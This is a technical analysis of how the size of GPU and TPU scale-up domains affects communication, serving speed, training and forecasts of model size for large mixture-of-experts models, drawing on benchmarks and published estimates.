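Since the phases have different needs, many operators run them on separate accelerators. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek does this in production, with a different expert group size for each phase. The KV cache then has to move from one set to the other. DeepSeek-V3's cache takes 70 kilobytes per token, so a 1,024-token prompt produces 72 megabytes, which a 400-gigabit network card can send in 1.4 milliseconds. This transfer happens once per request, so a scale-out network can handle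 it easily.

### What one expert layer sends

Suppose each GPU has 512 tokens to process with DeepSeek-V3. A token's representation has 7,168 values of two bytes each, and the GPU sends it to eight experts:

512 × 7,168 × 2 × 8 = 58.7 million bytes

If 64 GPUs share a domain in which each can send 900 gigabytes a second, this takes 0.065 milliseconds. If the same 64 GPUs are split into eight-GPU domains and experts are chosen evenly, seven eighths of the data, or 51 megabytes, has to leave the domain. At 50 gigabytes a second, that takes 1.03 milliseconds, about 16 times as long.

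The results also have to be sent back, so each of the model's roughly 60 such layers needs two exchanges. The about 120 exchanges in one pass take about 8 milliseconds in total in the large domain and 120 milliseconds in the divided one.

This calculation assumes that every chosen expert is on another GPU, the router spreads tokens evenly, links run at full speed, and GPUs do nothing else while sending. It also leaves out fixed delays. Uneven routing and fixed delays make the real exchange slower, but software can make it much faster.

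DeepSeek reduces the traffic by sending tokens to their experts at one byte per value instead of two, although the results return at two. When training V3, it also limited each token to experts in at most four servers. Each server needs only one copy of the token over InfiniBand, and its GPUs pass it on over the fast links between them. Together, these changes cut the outgoing data to at most 14.7 megabytes per GPU, which takes 0.29 milliseconds to send at 50 gigabytes a second.

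The remaining traffic can overlap with computation. DeepSeek splits a batch in two, so that one half computes while the other communicates. For its newer V4 models, it divided the experts into small groups, or waves. Each wave starts computing as soon as it has its tokens, while the next wave's tokens are in transit. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives speedups of 1.5 to 1.73 times for general serving, compared with software that does not combine the steps in this way.

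The same report derives how much bandwidth full overlap needs. Sending a token of h values to an expert and back takes 3h bytes. If the expert's inner layer has width d, its matrices require 6hd arithmetic operations. That is 2d operations per byte, or 6,144 in V4-Pro, so each gigabyte a second of bandwidth can keep up with 6.1 trillion operations a second. An Nvidia B200 can perform 2,250 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, so it needs 366 gigabytes a second. Its scale-up links provide more than twice that, but a 400-gigabit network card has enough bandwidth for only 14% of the GPU's peak speed.

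DeepSeek concludes that chip designers should aim for this balance because bandwidth beyond it brings diminishing returns. The argument applies more to faster links than to larger domains, since a larger domain lets more of the traffic use links that are already fast enough.

### When a pipeline can cross racks

Pope offered a simple test of whether pipeline traffic will hold up a cluster in which each stage occupies one rack. A token crosses to the next rack once per stage. Within the rack, it goes to each of its active experts and back in every layer. The time spent on scale-up traffic, divided by the time spent on scale-out traffic, is therefore

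(1/R) × active experts × layers per stage × 2

where R is the ratio of scale-up to scale-out bandwidth. If the result is at least one, the slower network finishes its part no later than the faster one. With Pope's ratio of eight and DeepSeek-V3's eight routed experts, even a single layer per rack gives a result of two.

The test is harder to pass with older network cards. At a ratio of 18, one layer per stage gives a result of 0.9 and two give 1.8. But a real pipeline would seldom use enough racks to have so few layers per stage. Spreading DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers over four racks puts about 15 in each stage and gives a result of 13. Even with 7:1 oversubscription between H100 islands, where the ratio was 63, the result would be close to four.

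Bandwidth is therefore rarely a reason to avoid pipelines between racks, though they have other drawbacks. In training, some stages sit idle while the pipeline fills with the first batches and while it empties after the last. Engineers reduce this idle time by dividing the work into many small batches, but chips process small batches less efficiently. Pipelines also make it awkward to build models in which a layer uses the results of much earlier layers.

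In serving, splitting a model into a pipeline across racks reduces the memory each GPU needs for weights, but not for the KV cache. With four stages, each rack stores a quarter of the weights and the KV cache for a quarter of the layers. But keeping all four racks busy takes four batches of users at once, so the cache takes as much memory per GPU as before.

The test also leaves out delay. Pope guessed that moving data to another rack takes a few milliseconds and warned that the guess could be off by a factor of ten. The guess looks high, because a batch of 2,048 DeepSeek-V3 tokens spread over 64 GPUs is less than half a megabyte per GPU, which takes nine microseconds to send at 50 gigabytes a second. A delay of milliseconds would have to come from slow software or congestion.

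### Measured gains in serving

In theory, large domains could make decode much faster. Zhao and colleagues estimated the maximum decode speed of DeepSeek-V3 with one expert per GPU and 32 tokens at a time. Over 400-gigabit InfiniBand, the two exchanges in a layer take 121 microseconds, which limits each user to 67 tokens a second. At the bandwidth of a GB200 NVL72, they take 6.7 microseconds, and the limit rises to about 1,200 tokens a second. Zhao and colleagues describe the second figure as purely theoretical, and it leaves out the fixed delays that account for most of the time in such short exchanges.

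Measured differences are much smaller. In May 2026 SemiAnalysis compared the GB200 NVL72 with eight-GPU B200 servers on DeepSeek R1, which has the same architecture as V3. Both systems used four-bit precision (FP4), Nvidia's Dynamo and TensorRT-LLM software, separate GPUs for prefill and decode, and prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each. Both also used multi-token prediction, in which the model guesses several tokens ahead and then checks the guesses together. Throughput counts prompt tokens as well as answers:

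| Tokens per second per user | GB200 NVL72, tokens per second per GPU | B200, tokens per second per GPU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14,125 | 12,292 | 1.15 |
| 75 | 9,379 | 6,968 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 6,781 | 3,047 | 2.23 |
| 125 | 4,130 | 941 | 4.39 |
| 150 | 1,922 | 583 | 3.30 |
| 200 | 432 | 332 | 1.30 |
| 250 | 186 | 193 | 0.97 |
| 275 | 103 | 126 | 0.82 |

The rack's advantage is largest at medium speeds and disappears at high speeds. At 25 tokens a second per user, its tokens cost almost the same as the B200's, after accounting for the rack's higher price per GPU. At 125 tokens a second, they cost about a quarter as much.

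The configurations help to explain this pattern. The rack spread its experts over 32 GPUs in the measurements on either side of the peak. At its highest speeds, above 200 tokens a second, it used groups of eight, like the B200 servers, and so made little use of its larger domain. SemiAnalysis attributes the B200's weakness at medium speeds to slow exchanges over Ethernet, but none of the B200 results it lists uses an expert group wider than eight. The benchmark therefore mostly measures the performance lost by staying inside a small domain, where each GPU holds 32 experts per layer instead of eight.

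The headline figure of 4.4 is also less certain than the others. SemiAnalysis lists no GB200 measurement between 91 and 164 tokens a second, so the value at 125 is an interpolation across a wide gap. The rack's lead is about 1.7 times at 91 tokens a second and about 2.3 times at 164.

A comparison on identical hardware gives a smaller gain. Nvidia's *Scaling Large MoE Models with Wide Expert Parallelism* reports tests of DeepSeek-R1 with TensorRT-LLM on a GB200 NVL72, using expert groups of different widths. At 100 tokens a second per user, groups of 32 GPUs delivered up to 1.8 times the throughput per GPU of groups of eight. Nvidia does not state the numerical precision and has an interest in selling racks, but the test isolates the effect of wider expert groups, the main thing that a larger domain makes practical. Nvidia says smaller models with fewer experts gain less, because communication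 overhead can outweigh the benefit of a wider group.

Other published comparisons are weaker evidence about the effect of domain size because they change several things at once. SemiAnalysis also measured Kimi K2.5 at FP4 with the vLLM software and found that the GB200 rack's peak throughput per GPU was 3.1 times the B200's. But only the rack ran prefill and decode on separate GPUs, and its best result came from a decode group of eight, which would have fitted inside one B200 server. In LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP*, the rack decoded 2.5 to 3.4 times as fast per GPU as H100s running the same SGLang software. That gain includes the effect of a newer chip with more memory, memory bandwidth and computing power.

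The GB200 and B200 comparison on DeepSeek R1 comes closer to isolating the effect of the domain, but the two products differ in other ways, and their GPUs were split differently between prefill and decode. The evidence supports a gain of about two times at medium speeds better than a gain of four times.

### Training on small domains

Training has less need for a large scale-up domain than inference does. It processes thousands of tokens per GPU at a time, so each time the GPU reads an expert's weights, it uses them for many tokens. There is also no user waiting for the next token.

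*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes the Allen Institute for AI's training runs on Nvidia B300 servers, which have eight-GPU domains and an 800-gigabit InfiniBand card for each GPU. The institute kept each expert group inside one server and used pipeline and data parallelism between servers. A model with 1.2 trillion parameters, trained on 512 GPUs, reached 858 trillion useful operations a second per GPU, compared with 903 trillion for a 13-billion-parameter model small enough to need neither expert nor pipeline parallelism.

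These figures are nearly equal, but the comparison favors the large model, which used eight-bit arithmetic while the small one used 16-bit. The runs also assigned tokens to experts at random, which balances the load. With a real router, throughput fell by about 9% in a 41-billion-parameter model. Even so, the runs show that training a trillion-parameter model does not require a rack-sized domain.

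Doubling the number of experts increased the model to 2.4 trillion parameters and its expert groups to 32 GPUs, so the exchanges had to cross InfiniBand. Throughput fell 20%, to 689. The run lasted only nine steps and used different communication software, so the drop does not cleanly measure how much leaving the domain reduces throughput. Still, it is far smaller than the 16-fold difference in transfer time might suggest.

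Another team had less success with overlap than DeepSeek did. In a test across two servers, communication slowed the expert computation running alongside it by 23% to 27%, because both needed the same parts of the GPU. Alternating between two half-batches raised training throughput by 1% on four GPUs, where perfect overlap could have added about 15%. The value of overlap depends heavily on the software and the workload, so it can't be assumed to replace a larger scale-up domain.

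In *CCL-Bench 1.0*, Ding, Oh and colleagues (2026) recorded a training run of a 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 256 A100 GPUs. They then kept the measured computing times and simulated networks with different domain sizes and bandwidths. With domains of four GPUs, 53% of communication time overlapped with computation. Increasing the domain size to 32, scale-up bandwidth sixfold and scale-out bandwidth twofold raised the share to 79%. Domains of 128 and a further doubling of both bandwidths raised it only to 81%.

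The gains flatten, but the simulation changed three things together, so domain size may not be the cause. Each expert group in the run had 32 GPUs, so a domain of 32 could already hold a whole group. The hidden share is also an imperfect guide to speed. In other runs, Ding and colleagues found that training could be slower even with more overlap, because some ways of splitting a model create extra traffic that is easy to hide.

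They also simulated doubling the domain from four to eight GPUs with everything else fixed. This cut the time per training step by 54% and 47% in two small runs, but by only 4% and 3% in runs on 128 and 256 GPUs. The researchers explain that the larger runs gained less because computation took up most of their time. In the largest run, doubling the domain would also reduce the share of expert traffic leaving it only from seven eighths to three quarters. The computing times came from A100s, so the results probably understate the gain for current GPUs, which compute faster and leave less time to hide communication.

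## What domain size implies for model size and compute forecasts

GPT-4 came out in 2023 and was rumoured to have more than a trillion parameters. For most of the next three years, few deployed models seemed to be much larger. In his 2026 interviews with Dylan Patel and Reiner Pope, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that this was because Nvidia's eight-GPU domains had too little memory for bigger models, while Google's pods had far more. His example was a model with five trillion parameters at one byte each, so its weights fill five terabytes. He allowed another five terabytes for users' KV caches.

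The table combines the memory per chip that Xu and colleagues list with rounded totals for Nvidia's racks.

| Scale-up domain | Accelerators | Memory | Domains needed for 10 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 0.64 TB | 16 |
| H200 server | 8 | 1.1 TB | 9 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 14 TB | 1 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 20 TB | 1 |
| TPU v6e pod | 256 | 8.8 TB | 2 |
| TPU Ironwood pod | 9,216 | 1,900 TB | 1 |

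### Storing the model

A small domain does not prevent a company from storing a large model because, as Pope replied, a pipeline can spread the weights over several domains. With P stages of E accelerators each, every accelerator needs this much memory:

m = W/(E × P) + b × C/E

Here W is the size of the weights, b is the number of users in a batch and C is the size of the cache for one user. Adding pipeline stages shrinks the weights term as far as necessary but does not change the cache term, because a longer pipeline also needs more batches in progress.

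GPT-4 may have been too big for one domain. Estimates of its size collected by Xu and colleagues range from 0.4 to 1.8 trillion parameters. At the upper end, its weights would fill three H100 servers at one byte per parameter.

KV caches can take up more memory than the model. At DeepSeek-V3's 70 kilobytes per token, a user with 100,000 tokens of context needs 7 gigabytes. Pope put an efficient batch at about 2,000 users. Their caches would fill 14 terabytes, about 20 times the size of the model at one byte per parameter. DeepSeek's cache is unusually compact, and *FengHuang* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025) says its compression method shrinks the cache by up to ten times. The paper also notes that maximum context lengths have grown from 8,000 tokens in Grok-1 to 160,000 in DeepSeek's models.

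### Reading the model

In Pope's view, larger domains help mainly because more accelerators can read the weights at once. In a large batch, practically every expert has some tokens to process, so each decoding pass reads all the weights, which takes

t = W/(E × β)

where β is the memory bandwidth of one accelerator. More pipeline stages do not shorten this time, because a token goes through them one after another.

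Nvidia rates the H100's memory at 3.35 terabytes a second, so eight H100s take 187 milliseconds to read five terabytes. A GPU in a GB200 rack reads about 8 terabytes a second, so the rack's 72 GPUs take 8.7 milliseconds. The larger domain accounts for a factor of nine and the faster memory for a factor of 2.4. At these speeds, an answer of 10,000 tokens would take half an hour on the H100s and a minute and a half on the rack.

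Small domains also make a large model expensive, because each reading of the weights serves fewer users. Suppose that each user has a 7-gigabyte cache, that caches fill all the memory left over by the five terabytes of weights, and that only reading memory takes time. The upper limits are then roughly:

| System | Users per batch | Time per token | Tokens per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 H100s in domains of 8 | 47 | 200 ms | 29 |
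| 72 Blackwell GPUs in domains of 8 | 140 | 94 ms | 190 |
| 72 Blackwell GPUs in one domain | 1,300 | 24 ms | 730 |

With the same Blackwell GPUs, a single large domain is about four times as fast for each user as smaller domains and produces about four times as many tokens. Real systems also spend time on computation and communication, which would narrow the gap. The measured gain on DeepSeek R1, which is small enough for one B200 server, was closer to twofold.

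Pope's formula assumes that only one domain at a time reads weights for a given token, but DeepSeek has many domains read weights at once. A reader pointed out in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a collection of posts on the forum LessWrong, that DeepSeek's smallest unit for decoding with V3 spread the model over 320 GPUs in 40 servers. If 320 H100s shared a five-trillion-parameter model in this way, they could read its weights in under five milliseconds. But the exchanges between experts would then have to cross the scale-out network, and DeepSeek estimates that this network limits even V3 to 67 tokens a second per user.

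Pope thought frontier labs mostly serve a model from a single domain, but Dylan Patel said they often split it across several.

### Reinforcement learning

Dylan Patel agreed that memory capacity and bandwidth were part of the explanation, but he put more weight on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to success.

An attempt by a five-trillion-parameter model takes five times as much compute as one by a one-trillion-parameter model. If the larger model needs only half as many attempts, its training still takes 2.5 times as long. If the lab then doubled the smaller model's attempts, the larger model would still take 25% longer. Researchers would have the smaller model sooner and could use it to help build the next one. Patel concluded that this favours smaller models "in every case, no matter what your hardware is".

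That conclusion is too strong. Patel chose the factor of two for illustration, and a larger advantage in learning would reverse the result. The factor of five is also doubtful for mixture-of-experts models, where computation depends on active rather than total parameters.

Domain size also affects reinforcement learning. The model writes each attempt one token at a time, so at the weight-reading speeds above, an attempt of 50,000 tokens takes 2.6 hours on the H100s and about seven minutes on a GB200 rack. In 90 days, a lab could run about 830 successive rounds of attempts with the H100s and 18,000 with the rack. Nesov likewise argued that slow attempts leave time for fewer training steps. Patel said that Google can train a larger model partly because it can put a thousand chips in one domain to speed up reinforcement learning, so his argument partly depends on the hypothesis it was meant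 to replace.

### What known model sizes can settle

Published parameter counts rule out the strictest version of the hypothesis, that a model must fit into one domain. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 slightly exceeds the memory of one H100 server, yet DeepSeek served it from eight-GPU servers. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would need five H100 servers for the weights alone.

Outsiders cannot determine how much domain size slowed the growth of the leading closed models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep their parameter counts secret. Patel said that Google's Gemini Pro is larger than GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus, as the hypothesis would predict, but he gave no figures. However, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum comment by another outsider, estimates that Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 are all smaller than the best size for the training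 compute of 2024. If this is right, Google chose a smaller model despite having very large domains, so memory cannot be the whole explanation.

Labs had other reasons to keep models small. A smaller model trained on more text costs less to serve, and better methods can make up for its size. Patel believes GPT-5.4 has fewer active parameters than GPT-4, though it is far more capable. Separating these causes would require knowing the sizes of closed models released before and after NVL72 racks became common, and which hardware served them.

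### Why counting chips is not enough

Forecasts of computing power usually count chips or add up their peak operations per second, as totals in "H100 equivalents" do. These methods can greatly underestimate progress in serving models. Patel said that at 100 tokens a second per user, Blackwell performs about 20 times as well as Hopper on DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5, although its peak operations per second are only two to three times higher.

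The figure of 20 combines several improvements. Patel named computing speed, memory bandwidth, faster links and the number of chips working together. In the five-trillion-parameter example, changing from H100s to Blackwell GPUs raises output per GPU more than sixfold with the domain size unchanged, and the larger domain multiplies it by about four again.

The ratio also depends on the chosen speed. As a system nears its maximum speed, it can serve only small batches, so its output per GPU falls sharply. The ratio is therefore very large at speeds the older system can barely reach and modest at lower speeds.

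None of this applies to ordinary training, which involves no decoding. Peak operations are a much better guide for training. Reinforcement learning falls in between because it includes a lot of decoding. A forecaster who uses one conversion factor between GPU generations will therefore be badly wrong about either training or fast serving.

A forecast that includes domain size must also account for how much of the domain the software uses. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, tested Google's Ironwood on Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, at eight-bit precision. At 20 tokens a second per user, Ironwood produced 5% more tokens per chip than Nvidia's B200, but at most speeds it did not beat Nvidia's GPUs. The serving method they describe divides the model among eight logical devices, two to a chip, so it needs only four of the 9,216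 chips a pod can contain.

Ironwood still cost about 19% less per token than the B200 at 100 tokens a second, because its chips are cheaper. A GB300 rack that ran prefill and decode separately delivered about 30% more performance per dollar than Ironwood at medium response times, but Ironwood's outside customers did not yet have fully optimised software for separating the two. The B200 also did better at four-bit precision, which Ironwood does not support directly. Price, number format and software all affected the ranking, and the tests provide little evidence of how much a large TPU domain could help a much bigger model.

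### Forecasts based on domain size

Nesov's forecasts are unusual in accounting for domain size. In a post written when Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 were the current flagships, he predicted that OpenAI would need until mid to late 2026 to install enough NVL72 racks for a much larger flagship. He also thought Google and Anthropic might be serving flagships with tens of trillions of parameters on Ironwood around the end of 2026. OpenAI released new flagships in the second half of 2026, but without parameter counts, the timing is only weak evidence that his prediction was right.

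In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), Nesov revises the earlier numbers and estimates that the largest models of 2026 have about 10 trillion parameters and that Nvidia's racks can serve them comfortably. He now allows for short pipelines across several domains and assumes each parameter takes half a byte.

Its method is to ask how many domains a pipeline can have if every user is to get 80 tokens a second. Nesov assumes that guessing ahead produces three tokens per pass, so a pass may take 37.5 milliseconds. Weights fill half the memory and caches the other half. If an accelerator takes T to read its entire memory, a pass through N domains takes

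(N + 1) × T/2

because a user waits for the weights in every domain and, in total, for one domain's worth of caches. T is about 20 milliseconds for an H100, which allows two servers, and 24 for a GB200, which allows two racks. The GB300 has more memory but no more bandwidth, so T rises to 36 milliseconds and only one rack meets the target. Its maximum model size is therefore lower than the GB200's, which illustrates Pope's point that bandwidth matters more than capacity.

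Nesov compares these limits with the model size that makes the best use of each year's training compute:

| Year of model | Training compute, operations | Best size, parameters | Serving limit, parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| 2024 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 4.2 trillion | 1.1 to 1.3 trillion |
| 2025 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 7.2 trillion | 27 trillion |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 10 trillion | 20 to 27 trillion |
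| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 30 trillion | 83 trillion |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 240 trillion | 442 trillion |

On these figures, domain size limited models most in 2024 and has limited them less since. The jump in 2028 comes partly from assuming that models will have 30 total parameters per active parameter instead of eight. The serving limit for that year also depends on Rubin Ultra racks, which Nvidia has not yet delivered.

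The serving limits are less strict than the table suggests. By the same formula, seven H100 servers could have served the 4.2-trillion-parameter model of 2024 at about 37 tokens a second, which is fast enough for a chatbot but slow for a model that reasons at length before answering. The method also keeps each expert group within one domain, which DeepSeek did not do. Nesov acknowledges this but doubts that wider groups would stay fast for models too big for a few domains, because every layer would incur the scale-out network's delay twice.

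### Limits on training

Communication also limits training. To do more computation in the same time, a lab has to use more chips, and each chip then gets a smaller share of the work. Eventually, moving the data takes longer than computing with it. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* (2024) estimated that this would start to limit training runs above 2 × 10²⁸ operations.

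It placed a harder limit, the "latency wall", at 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Each training step has to pass forwards and backwards through every layer before the next can begin, so only a limited number of steps fit into a run, however many chips a lab has. Larger batches would process the same amount of text in fewer steps, but beyond a certain batch size the model learns little more per step. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* had already treated the latency wall as one of four constraints on growth.

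Epoch AI thought in November 2024 that training might run into these limits in about three years. Nesov's estimate for the largest models of 2026 is 15 times below the lower limit, and he expects models to reach it in 2028. Epoch AI's forecast is therefore still untested, and its date looks slightly early. Larger domains and faster links should also raise the limit, since Epoch AI based its estimate on H100-era hardware.

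Distance is less of an obstacle. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concluded that data parallelism could feasibly spread a 10-gigawatt training run over 23 sites on a 4,800-kilometre fibre network. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the network's length, about as long as the GB200 rack in the earlier example takes to produce a token.
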